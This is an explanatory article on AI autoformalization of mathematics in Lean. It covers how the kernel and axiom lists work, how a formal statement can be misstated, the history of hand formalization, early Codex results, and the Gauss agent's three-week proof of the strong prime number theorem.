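# Autoformalization of research-level proofs by AI agents

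## How a computer checks a mathematical proof

Formalization means writing definitions, statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. When an AI system does this from a text written for people, it is called autoformalization. For decades, specialists formalized proofs by hand, and teams planned on years for a single large theorem. AI agents are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system, a search engine and the proof checker. Since September 2025, they have formalized several large theorems in weeks or days, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups.

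Much of the interest in checking proofs by computer comes from the prospect of relying on mathematics that nobody has read. AI systems now write proofs faster than people can referee them, and some run to millions of lines. If a computer has checked every step, a reader might accept the theorem without following the argument, but whether that is reasonable depends on what the computer has checked.

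### What a written proof leaves out

Specialists write journal proofs for other specialists. They skip the steps that these readers can supply, cite earlier papers for the rest, and sometimes rely on facts that everyone in the field knows but nobody has published. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) mentions such folklore results, along with gaps in the literature that only experts know about. Rothgang, a member of a formalization group at the University of Bonn, still considers the foundations of the fields solid. Mistakes are more likely in new papers, and other people tend to find them when they try to use the results.

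Even a very short proof leaves a lot out. Take Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes. Given any number n, pick a prime factor p of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. If p were n or less, it would divide n!, so it would also divide the difference between n! + 1 and n!, which is 1. No prime divides 1. Most mathematicians would call that proof complete. Most formalization work of this kind is done in a language called Lean, and the version of the proof on Lean's home page needs several steps before it reaches Euclid's argument. It first defines a prime and a factorial, then proves separately that every number above 1 has a prime factor, that a factorial is always positive, and that each number from 1 to n divides n!.

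At a finer level of detail, a formal proof includes steps too small for a human reader to notice. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number. The university lecture *Introduction to Lean* explains that n + 0 = n therefore holds by computation alone, while 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction.

People who formalize mathematics do not start from scratch each time, because they can cite a library. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, by Rothgang's count, from 770 contributors. Sixty people review contributions, and 28 of them can accept contributions into the library. A formal proof cites a Mathlib lemma much as a paper cites another paper, except that the computer has already checked the lemma in the same way. If a proof needs a result that Mathlib lacks, somebody has to formalize that result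 too, along with anything it depends on that is also missing. A thirty-page proof can therefore take many thousands of lines to formalize.

### From source code to verdict

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning a program that checks a proof as its author builds it. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Other proof assistants, such as Rocq and Isabelle, work in broadly similar ways.

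The following file is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. It needs nothing beyond what comes with Lean.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines `IsEven n` to mean that n = 2k for some number k. `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers, and `Prop` marks the result as a proposition, something that can be true or false.

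The next two lines are the formal statement, the part of the code that states the theorem. After the theorem's name, the code lists what is given: two numbers m and n, a hypothesis `hm` that m is even, and a hypothesis `hn` that n is even. The claim, that m + n is even, comes after the colon at the end of the line. The word `by` begins the proof.

The line with `hm` unpacks the first hypothesis. Since m is even, it is twice some number, here called a, and the equation m = 2a is called `ha`. The line with `hn` does the same for n, with b and `hb`. The `refine` line then gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n. The question mark stands for what remains to be proved, m + n = 2(a + b). In the last line, `rw`, short for rewrite, replaces m by 2a and n by 2b, then multiplies out the right-hand side using `Nat.mul_add`, a lemma that comes with Lean. Both sides are now 2a + 2b, which completes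 the proof.

Commands such as `obtain` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that construct the proof. The proof they construct is a term, an expression in a much simpler core language. Lean treats a proposition as a type, just as `Nat` is a type, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some number has a property is a pair containing the number and a proof that it has the property. So the proof of `even_add_even` is a function that takes m, n and the two evenness proofs, which are themselves pairs, and returns a new pair containing the number a + b and a proof that its double is m + n.

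The term goes to the kernel, the small program that checks every step of a finished Lean proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes the procedure. The kernel first checks that the theorem's name is not already taken and that the statement is a well-formed type. It then works out the term's type, which is the proposition the term proves, and compares it with the statement. The two can be written differently as long as they agree after computation, so 2² and 4 count as the same. If they agree, the kernel records the theorem under its name and later proofs can cite it. Otherwise, Lean reports an error.

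The kernel checks only the terms that tactics produce. A faulty tactic can waste its user's time, but if it produces a wrong term, the kernel rejects it. Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion. However complicated the search for a proof, trust in the result depends only on a small checker.

One more step remains, because a term can be correct and still rest on an assumption. The command `#print axioms even_add_even` lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through the lemmas it cites. Ordinary Lean mathematics rests on three:

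- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician groups objects together, as 1/2 and 2/4 make one fraction, the members of a group become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one object, a proof may pick one. The law that every proposition is either true or false depends on it in Lean.

Anyone can add further axioms, and Lean has no way to test whether they are true. The Lean manual's chapter *Axioms* gives a two-line example. The first line declares a false proposition as an axiom, and the second uses it to prove 2 = 5. The kernel accepts the proof because the conclusion does follow from the axiom, so the problem is visible only in the list of axioms.

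The axiom list also shows whether a proof is unfinished. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a proof to be written later. If `sorry` replaced the last line of the file above, Lean would issue a warning and continue, and the axiom list would include `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything. The warning is easy to spot on the theorem itself, but a `sorry` is much easier to miss when it is in a lemma that the theorem depends on only indirectly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that the editor still shows check marks beside the theorem in that case. The axiom list would still include `sorryAx`, so it matters more than the check marks in a development of a million lines.

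### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. If n is 3 or more, no positive a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a long-running project to formalize its proof, also writes a blog about Lean called Xena. His post there, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), contains a faulty attempt to state the theorem, which amounts to this:

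```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : Nat, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The code compiles, and at a glance it looks right. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Put a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, and the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. One more line is enough to prove that:

```lean
theorem not_fermat : ¬ Fermat := fun h => h 3 0 0 0 (Nat.le_refl 3) rfl
```

Here `h` stands for a supposed proof of `Fermat`. Applied to the exponent 3 and three zeros, `h` would show that 0³ + 0³ differs from 0³. The final `rfl` proves that they are equal, which gives the contradiction.

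A false statement can compile in Lean because a `def` only gives a proposition a name. Lean checks that the formula makes sense, for example that it doesn't use a triangle as an exponent, but not that it is true. A `theorem` also needs a term that proves the statement, and no such term exists for `Fermat`. Mathematicians use the word "theorem" for both the statement and its proof, which does little harm in conversation, but confusing the two in Lean can be a serious mistake. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, points out that it is easy to define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5, and that this proves nothing.

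The repair is short. A teaching file, LeanCourse's *S02 Overview*, adds the condition that the product of the three numbers is not 0.

Buzzard's misstatement is fairly harmless, since anyone who tried to prove it would fail. A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true is worse. Suppose the person repairing the statement accidentally types a < 0 instead of 0 < a. No natural number is less than 0, so the condition never holds, and the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. A one-line proof would pass the kernel with a clean list of axioms, and the theorem would still be named `Fermat`. No check inside Lean can catch this, because the proof is valid for the statement as written. Someone who knows what the statement should mean has to read it.

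Mathlib already contains formal statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and its maintainers have checked that both match the usual mathematical statements. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the Lean community asks that a Lean expert confirm the translation into Lean.

### What a reader must still trust

When Lean accepts a proof, a reader who wants to believe the theorem still has to trust these things:

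1. The formal statement, and every definition that it uses. A statement may be one line long and depend on a definition in another file, which depends on others in turn. Somebody who wanted to mislead could alter one of the deep definitions, or use look-alike characters to hide the change.
2. The axioms in the list, and the soundness of the logic to which they belong. Lean's manual describes the three standard axioms as known to be consistent. Any other entry needs its own justification.
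3. The kernel. It is a program, and programs have bugs; Lean has already had a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false.
4. The machine, which here means the processor, the operating system and the compiler that built the kernel, along with whatever software carried the proof to the kernel unaltered.

The kernel is small for software. When Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users in *Trusted codebase size* how many lines of code one has to trust, Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 for the official kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for independent ones, adding that some of this might be wrong.

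The independent kernels can reduce the third risk. Lean can export a proof to a plain file, and anyone can write a program that checks such files without using Lean's code. An invalid proof checked by both programs would then get through only if each had a bug that made it accept that proof. By late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed more than thirty checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The site runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Several of the newer checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, while the official kernel classified all 247 correctly. This is good evidence that the official kernel doesn't have the kinds of bug people have thought to test for, but weaker evidence that it has no other kinds.

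Software outside the kernel matters more when the proof comes from a stranger. Lean is a full programming language, and building someone else's project means running their code, which could in principle tamper with the files or with the check itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes an honest proof attempt, which may contain mistakes, from a malicious one, which is meant to mislead. As a precaution, it treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is not a claim about what any particular AI system was doing, but it sets the standard for most large formalizations since 2025. For such cases the manual recommends Comparator, a tool that tests whether a submitted proof proves exactly a given trusted statement, using only permitted axioms.

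The reader does not need to trust a proof's author. The computer compares the proof term with the theorem's statement in the same way whether the proof came from a Fields medallist or from a language model that failed many times first. Machine-written proofs are often ugly and roundabout, but a term of the right type proves the theorem regardless of its style.

A proof's length also stops affecting how reliably it is checked, which is probably the largest gain for AI mathematics. A human referee's attention fades over a thousand pages, so errors become more likely to slip by. A kernel applies the same rules to the last line as to the first, so a longer proof mainly takes more computing. The export file for all of Mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes. By the Lean Kernel Arena's estimate, the official kernel checks it in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest independent checker in about one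 minute. A person still has to read the definitions a statement depends on, even if they run to five thousand lines.

### Translating a statement, translating a proof, finding a proof

News that an AI system has "done a theorem in Lean" can refer to tasks of very different difficulty.

Translating a statement means writing the definitions and the formal statement, with no proof. People do this for open problems too. In November 2026 a contributor submitted a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, to a collection of conjectures kept by Google DeepMind. According to Xena, it took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacked several ideas the conjecture uses. The kernel helps least with translating statements, because a translation can compile without being faithful, that is, without having the same meaning as the written original.

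A formalizer translating a proof has a written argument to follow and must supply whatever its author left out. The kernel helps greatly because it accepts or rejects the proof of each lemma, so a person or an agent can keep trying until one passes. The accepted proof need not follow the original. If the paper's argument for a lemma is wrong but the lemma is true, a capable formalizer may prove it another way. The finished code then establishes the theorem without showing that the paper's own proof was sound.

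When an AI system looks for a new proof, it has no written argument to start from. It may work out the idea in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean, or search in Lean directly. If nobody has refereed the argument, the kernel's check may be the main or only reason to believe the result. An undetected error in the statement is then more harmful than it would be for a theorem that mathematicians have known for decades.

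The boundary between translating a proof and finding one is not sharp, because filling a large gap in a paper can amount to new mathematics. The proof term that the kernel checks does not show whether the proof was translated or new, so benchmarks have to separate the two by their choice of problems. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, lean-eval, generally avoids open problems and prefers ones with a published solution. A high score there is evidence that a system can formalize known mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can discover new mathematics.

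## To mid-2025: formalization by hand and the first machine translations

The effort and limits of formalizing by hand are now history, but they shaped what mathematicians expected, and so how surprising the results since September 2025 were.

### Why mathematicians formalized proofs

In August 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs. The balls in that arrangement fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The proof combined a long text with large computer calculations. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years before quitting, exhausted. Every claim they examined in detail was essentially correct, but they could not check everything. The full proof came out in 2006 without their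 complete certification.

By then Hales had begun trying to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, including the computer calculations. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in 2014, using the older proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Hales estimates that formalizing the 300 pages of text and three computer programs took about half a million lines of code and 20 work-years. Checking one part, a collection of nearly a thousand inequalities, took about 5,000 processor hours.

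The formal statement is short. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that any spherical container of radius r ≥ 1 holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² of their centers. Dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and the error c/r approaches zero as the container grows. Hales was careful to keep the theory of volume out of the statement, so readers have fewer definitions to check.

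Flyspeck settled the conjecture but did not show that the 1998 proof was correct, because Hales had rewritten the argument around a new way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. Hales, Adams and colleagues therefore do not claim in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) that the original was free of error. They corrected hundreds of small mistakes and one serious one in the hardest part of the original text.

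Peter Scholze was not entirely sure of one of his own proofs, though other mathematicians trusted them. The proof concerned "liquid" vector spaces, part of a new approach to geometry that he was developing with Dustin Clausen. Johan Commelin was interested in checking it in Lean but thought this could take a year or more. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Commelin worried that everyone else would be indifferent to the result because they already considered the theorem proved. At Commelin's request, Scholze publicly vouched for the importance of the work in a challenge posted on Kevin Buzzard's blog on December 5, 2020.

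They called the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Commelin led it, Adam Topaz contributed much of the background theory, and sixteen others joined the formalization. Scholze, the theorem's author, answered mathematical questions. They finished on July 14, 2022 (Lean community, *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, 2022). Formalizing this single theorem took about nineteen months.

Mathematicians also had reasons other than doubt to formalize a proof. The Feit–Thompson theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be broken down into commutative pieces. The 1963 proof filled an issue of a journal, and group theorists had since simplified it. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues (2013) report in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that fifteen people formalized the simplified proof over six years in the proof assistant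 Coq, now called Rocq. The code ran to more than 150,000 lines, with about 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. They had to correct or rephrase only a few arguments. The main difficulty was combining several branches of algebra, and much of the code was a library that others could reuse.

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture was formalized much faster. It says that if adding the members of a set of strings of 0s and 1s to each other produces few new strings, then a small number of shifted copies of a subgroup no larger than the set cover the set. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved it in November 2023. Tao then organized a formalization in Lean just to show that it could be done, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023) reports that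 volunteers completed it within a month. It helped that the paper was only 33 pages long and, as Watkins (2025) notes in *Proof assistants (part 2)*, mostly self-contained.

### How a blueprint divides the work

All those volunteers could work at once because they had a blueprint, a detailed written plan that splits a proof into small lemmas and records which depend on which. Flyspeck had one too, in which Hales made the chapters as independent as possible and broke long proofs into short lemmas. Each lemma had a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, so that the text and the formal proof still matched when the numbering changed. Scholze's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023) is a version of his lecture notes edited and expanded by Commelin and Patrick Massot.

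In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` lets people prove the lemmas in any order. A small example, using the definition `IsEven` and the theorem `even_add_even` from earlier:

```lean
theorem even_mul (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) : IsEven (m * n) := by
  sorry

theorem even_square_add (m : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) :
    IsEven (m * m + m) :=
  even_add_even _ _ (even_mul m m hm) hm
```

The theorem `even_mul` states that an even number times any number is even, and nobody has proved it yet. The theorem `even_square_add` states that m² + m is even when m is, and its proof is complete because it can cite `even_mul` by name. One person can prove `even_square_add` while a stranger proves `even_mul`, and they need to agree only on the statement of `even_mul`.

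More than 20 people worked on the Freiman–Ruzsa project in this way. Tao said in an interview, excerpted in Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, that he managed the overall direction without checking contributions line by line, because Lean checked them. Tao (2023) called the effect "decoupling". A contributor can prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument, and a mathematician who understands the argument can write the blueprint without knowing Lean well.

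Someone still has to write the blueprint and choose the definitions, and this work is hard to divide into small tasks. Tao wrote most of the Freiman–Ruzsa blueprint before most of the Lean work began, but he thought a larger project would need a significant group of people for the blueprint alone. Loose coordination also left Flyspeck with three libraries for handling lists, which came from different proof assistants and differed in subtle ways. Even with a blueprint, a project needs people with time to work on it. Software engineers with a few free hours at weekends made slow progress on the prime number theorem blueprint, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

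### The cost of a page

The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the written proof. It was four or five for the two books behind the Feit–Thompson formalization. Blanqui (2018), in *blow-up factor*, reports that 174 pages became 20,953 lines of code for one book and 154 pages became 19,741 for the other. These rates, 120 and 128 lines a page, are similar even though the books use quite different methods.

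The factor of four or five leaves out most of the work. Almost 80% of the code was theory that the proof needed but Coq's libraries lacked, including much linear algebra and Galois theory. Estimating the effort of a formalization therefore meant considering how much of the background was already formalized, as well as the length of the paper.

Estimates of how long formalization takes were discouraging. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that one page of an undergraduate textbook took a work-week, or 40 hours. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) collects later figures. In 2008 Hales also estimated a week per page, or $150 at an outsourced wage. In 2014 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison thought that an expert in ideal conditions could formalize half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. When Tao formalized part of a paper in October 2023, each line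 of the proof took about an hour. At forty lines to a page, that is again a work-week per page, though Tao was still new to Lean.

At 40 hours a page, a 33-page paper would take one person 1,320 hours, or about eight months. But research papers are denser than textbooks, and a single sentence can cite a result that nobody has formalized. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) supposes that a research page takes 20 times as much effort. A 166-page paper would then need 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours, more than 60 years of full-time work.

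The multiplier of 20 is a guess, and Flyspeck suggests that it is too high. Flyspeck took twenty work-years of 2,000 hours each for 300 pages, or about 133 hours a page. That is a little over three times the textbook rate, including the work on the computer calculations. At that rate, a 166-page paper would still take one person about eleven years.

Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer, thought such figures put people off unnecessarily. He had written computer-checked proofs for four of his own papers, and each had taken a few weeks. One ran to 9,951 lines, which makes the work sound much longer than it was. He estimated a few months each for two other papers, for which the libraries lacked background material. These are favorable cases for formalization because he already understood the proofs. He also warned against extrapolating from a handful of examples.

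### The first translations by language models

Researchers had tried for decades to automate the translation, mostly with fixed rules or specially designed languages. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that a general language model could do some of it without training for the task. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few mathematical problems with their Isabelle translations, followed by a new problem to translate. They checked 150 of its translations by hand, all of problem statements from school competitions, with 50 each from algebra, number theory and intermediate algebra. Of these, 38 (25.3%) were perfect.

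This was surprising because Codex had been trained on so little Isabelle. The largest archive of Isabelle proofs could have made up at most 0.18% of its training data, and almost none of that code was paired with an English version. Yet Codex correctly translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. In its translation, the existence of such a function is an assumption and the goal is to derive a contradiction.

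Codex's most common fault, which affected 46 of the 150 translations, was failing to match an ordinary phrase with the library's definition. For example, it often missed that "the greatest possible value" corresponds to an existing Isabelle function. Given a problem about a linear function, it wrote `linear f`, a name it had made up. In 15 cases Isabelle lacked a definition that the problem needed.

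Wu and colleagues also ran Codex on 3,908 problems from the same three subjects. Of the translations, 3,363 (86%) were syntactically correct, but the sample they checked by hand suggests that far fewer had the right meaning. The translations were still useful as practice problems for a separate program that searched for proofs. After two rounds of training on the proofs it found, the program's success rate on a standard set of competition problems rose from 29.9% to 35.2%. A mistranslated problem can still be a true statement with a proof worth learning from, so training could tolerate errors that would ruin a formalization of a particular theorem.

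None of this came close to translating a research proof. Wu and colleagues translated only statements, and chose competition problems partly because Isabelle's libraries already covered most of the concepts. When they tried the standard topology theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact, Codex failed to distinguish a product of spaces from other kinds of product. A research paper can depend on dozens of concepts that no library contains, which a translator must define before stating the theorem.

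Codex also couldn't correct a name it had invented, because it wrote each translation in one attempt, without searching the library or seeing the proof assistant's error messages. A person who types a name that doesn't exist gets an error and looks up the right one.

Models of the time could also typically process only a few thousand words at once. Wu and colleagues pointed out that a model would need whole theories in its input to use newly written definitions, and these were too long to fit. The Feit–Thompson project had thousands of definitions, and a poor choice early on could cause trouble much later. A model could not plan around such choices with most of the project missing from its input.

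Newer models helped only slowly. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) reported that GPT-4 still struggled to translate statements. During the Freiman–Ruzsa project, Tao used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for single lines. Once he had formalized one quantity, he could describe a similar one in a comment, and Copilot would often adapt the code correctly. In September 2025, *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) still listed automatically judging whether a translation matches its original in meaning as a fundamental challenge.

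### What experts expected in mid-2025

AI systems had become much better at competition problems by then. In July 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad using Lean, according to a timeline kept by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. But an olympiad problem needs few definitions beyond those in the library, and its solution is short. People planning large formalizations still expected to need months or years of human work.

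In May 2025, Bernstein estimated that formalizing a suitable paper would take a few weeks, or a few months if background was missing, which was optimistic for its time. A project to formalize Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, ran from June 2024 to August 2025. Buzzard had a five-year grant to work on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. His goal was only to reduce the theorem to major results from the 1980s, which others would still have to formalize, but SPP 2026's *Formalizations in LEAN*, a post on a German mathematics program's blog, still called the plan extremely ambitious.

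## September 2025: the strong prime number theorem in three weeks

On September 11, 2025, the company Math, Inc. announced that Gauss, its autoformalization agent, had produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem in three weeks. Volunteers led by Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University and Terence Tao had started formalizing the prime number theorem in January 2024 and had reached a weaker form of it after about eighteen months. The comparison overstates Gauss's advantage, because the agent built on the volunteers' work and people guided it closely.

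### Three forms of one theorem

The function π(x) counts the primes up to x. The prime number theorem states that the ratio of π(x) to x/log x approaches 1 as x grows, where log is the natural logarithm. A better approximation is Li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The formula x/log x gives 72,382, and Li(x) gives 78,627.

Stronger forms of the theorem limit the error. The strong form is

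π(x) = Li(x) + O(x·exp(−c√(log x))).

This means that, for some positive constant c and all large x, π(x) and Li(x) differ by at most a fixed multiple of x·exp(−c√(log x)).

The Lean proofs use a weighted count of primes and their powers, which is easier to handle than a plain count of primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Let ψ(x) be the sum of Λ(n) over all n up to x. For x = 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 contribute log 2 each, 3 and 9 contribute log 3 each, and 5 and 7 contribute log 5 and log 7. So ψ(10) = log 2520, or about 7.83. In this form, the prime number theorem is the statement that ψ(x) is close to x. *Prime Number Theorem And* (2026), the volunteers' blueprint, has three versions of it.

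| Form | Error in ψ(x) = x + … | Error as a share of x, for x = 10^100 and c = 1 | First Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | smaller than any fixed share of x, eventually | no figure | volunteers, April 2024 |
| Medium | O(x·exp(−c(log x)^(1/10))) | 0.18 | volunteers, mid-2025 |
| Strong | O(x·exp(−c√(log x))) | 0.00000026 | Gauss, September 2025 |

The figures for 10^100 ignore the constant factor in the O term. The natural logarithm of 10^100 is about 230.3. Its square root is about 15.17, which gives exp(−15.17) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, and its tenth root is about 1.72, which gives exp(−1.72) ≈ 0.18. For the medium form to give an error as small as 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, x would need about 280 billion digits.

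### Where the error term comes from

The proof uses the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, where s is a complex number. The sum makes sense when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function extends to every other s except s = 1, where it goes to infinity. Its connection with the primes is that −ζ′(s)/ζ(s) equals the sum of Λ(n)/n^s. An integral along a vertical line to the right of 1 recovers ψ(x) from this sum:

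ψ(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ −(ζ′(s)/ζ(s)) · (x^s/s) ds.

The size of x^s is x to the power of the real part of s, so the integral becomes smaller if the line moves left. When the line passes s = 1, the infinity there contributes exactly x, the main term. Whatever remains is the error. But ζ′/ζ also goes to infinity wherever ζ is zero, so the line can move only through a region known to contain no zeros. (The integral as written doesn't converge well enough for a rigorous proof. The volunteers smooth the cutoff at x, which costs an extra error that they can make small.)

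The known zero-free region narrows with height. For the medium form, the volunteers proved that up to height T there are no zeros within A/(log T)⁹ of the line with real part 1, for some constant A. The strong form needs a region of width F/log T, where F is also a constant. If log T is 10 and both constants are 1, the width is a billionth for the medium form and a tenth for the strong form.

These widths determine the exponents in the theorem. Stopping the integral at height T introduces an error of about x/T. In the strong case, the error on the shifted line is about x · x^(−F/log T). The best T makes these errors equal, so (log T)² = F log x and T = exp(√(F log x)), which gives the square root in the theorem. In the medium case, the same calculation gives (log T)¹⁰ = A log x, which leads to a tenth root.

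To prove that the wider region contains no zeros, the blueprint starts from a school identity, 3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)², which is never negative. Suppose that ζ has a zero at σ + it. Applying the identity to each term of the sum for −ζ′/ζ, slightly to the right of 1 at distance δ, gives

4/(1 + δ − σ) ≤ 3/δ + D log t

for a constant D. The left side comes from the supposed zero, and 3/δ comes from the infinity at s = 1. Choosing δ = 1/(2D log t) makes the right side 7D log t, and rearranging gives σ ≤ 1 − 1/(14D log t). So a zero can't be closer to the line than that.

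The hard part is showing that everything else adds up to no more than D log t. This uses the Borel–Carathéodory theorem from complex analysis. If an analytic function f has f(0) = 0 and its real part is at most M on a disc of radius R, then |f| is at most 2Mr/(R − r) on any smaller disc of radius r. An upper bound on the size of ζ limits only the real part of its logarithm. Once the nearby zeros have been divided out, the theorem turns this into a bound on the whole logarithm, and then on its derivative, ζ′/ζ.

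Mathlib had very little of this. In *Workshop on PNT+*, Kontorovich lists complex analysis among the library's least developed areas at the late undergraduate and early graduate level. Mathlib also lacked Fourier inversion when the project began. It did have a theorem implying that a well-behaved function integrates to zero around any rectangle, and Kontorovich proposed doing all the necessary complex analysis with rectangles.

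### Eighteen months of volunteer work

Kontorovich and Tao's project, PrimeNumberTheorem+ (PNT+), began on January 31, 2024. Part of the motivation was Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof would need the Chebotarev density theorem, a much more general result about primes. Mathlib did not yet have even the prime number theorem. Other teams had formalized the prime number theorem four times since 2005, in Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath. The PNT+ volunteers proved the weak form on April 8, 2024.

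Three weeks later, in *Update*, Kontorovich (2024) set the strong form aside because the method he had in mind needed so much complex analysis that it seemed a detour from Chebotarev. By then he had learned that Song and Yao had just formalized the strong form in Isabelle. Their *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term* (2024) gives an explicit value for c, 1/3653. Kontorovich tried and failed to work out their method from about 5,000 lines of Isabelle code. In February 2025 Shuhao Song offered to help with the Lean version, and Kontorovich suggested the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which he called a "rate-limiting step".

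Work on the medium form went slowly until June 2025, when the Simons Foundation hosted a two-week Lean workshop in New York. In its second week, participants spent five eight-hour days on the remaining lemmas, and Kontorovich added the last step.

So Gauss's proof was the first of the strong form in Lean, but not the first in any proof assistant. According to Kontorovich's slides, Song and Yao's Isabelle formalization took one month. Isabelle had a much bigger library of complex analysis, so they could cite many results that Gauss had to prove. Even so, their month is a better guide than the volunteers' eighteen months to how long experts working full time would have needed.

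### What Gauss wrote and what people supplied

Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, the description of the published code, gives its size as about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss generated four files, which cover complex analysis, the derivative of log ζ, the zeta function and the zero-free region. Three more files, including the one with the final theorem, were adapted from PNT+ code. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a thread that the company opened on the Lean community's chat site, explained that adapting them meant changing a few statements, in particular the exponent, and using Gauss to repair the proofs. Kevin Buzzard asked whether the company had trained the system on PNT+, which it had not.

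People wrote the blueprint, although language models drafted some of the informal proofs. Gauss mostly started from the lemmas that depend on nothing else and worked toward the theorem. When it failed to prove a lemma, it reported a likely reason: the Lean statement was wrong, the step was too big, or sometimes the blueprint contained a false statement. A mathematician then corrected the text or added intermediate lemmas. One lemma about antiderivatives eventually had a network of smaller lemmas supporting it.

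The blueprint was unusually fine-grained. Adam Topaz, who had worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, thought that most of its lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary written proof, though he found the result really impressive. Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense but said that Gauss had improved during the project and could fill larger gaps closer to the final theorem. Humans therefore did a good part of the mathematical planning, and we can't tell from this project how Gauss would have done with only a textbook chapter to work from.

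People also checked the Lean statements that mattered most. Jason Rute, a regular in these discussions, gave an example of what can go wrong:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts this, but it treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers unless told otherwise. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and the theorem becomes 0 < 1. An agent that later needs the fact about one half can't use the lemma. Poiroux confirmed that errors of this general kind had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the faulty lemma and sometimes used it. Many faulty statements were impossible to prove, and in those cases a person had to step in.

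A faulty intermediate lemma wastes time but can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks every use of it. The same slip in the final statement would be serious. If somebody wrote the exponent in the strong form as `1/2` and Lean treated it as natural-number division, which rounds down, the exponent would be 0 and (log x)⁰ would be 1. The error term would then be a constant multiple of x, and the theorem would show only that ψ(x) is at most some multiple of x, which mathematicians have known since the 1850s. Gauss's result is easier to trust on this point because the final statement came from the volunteers, with few changes.

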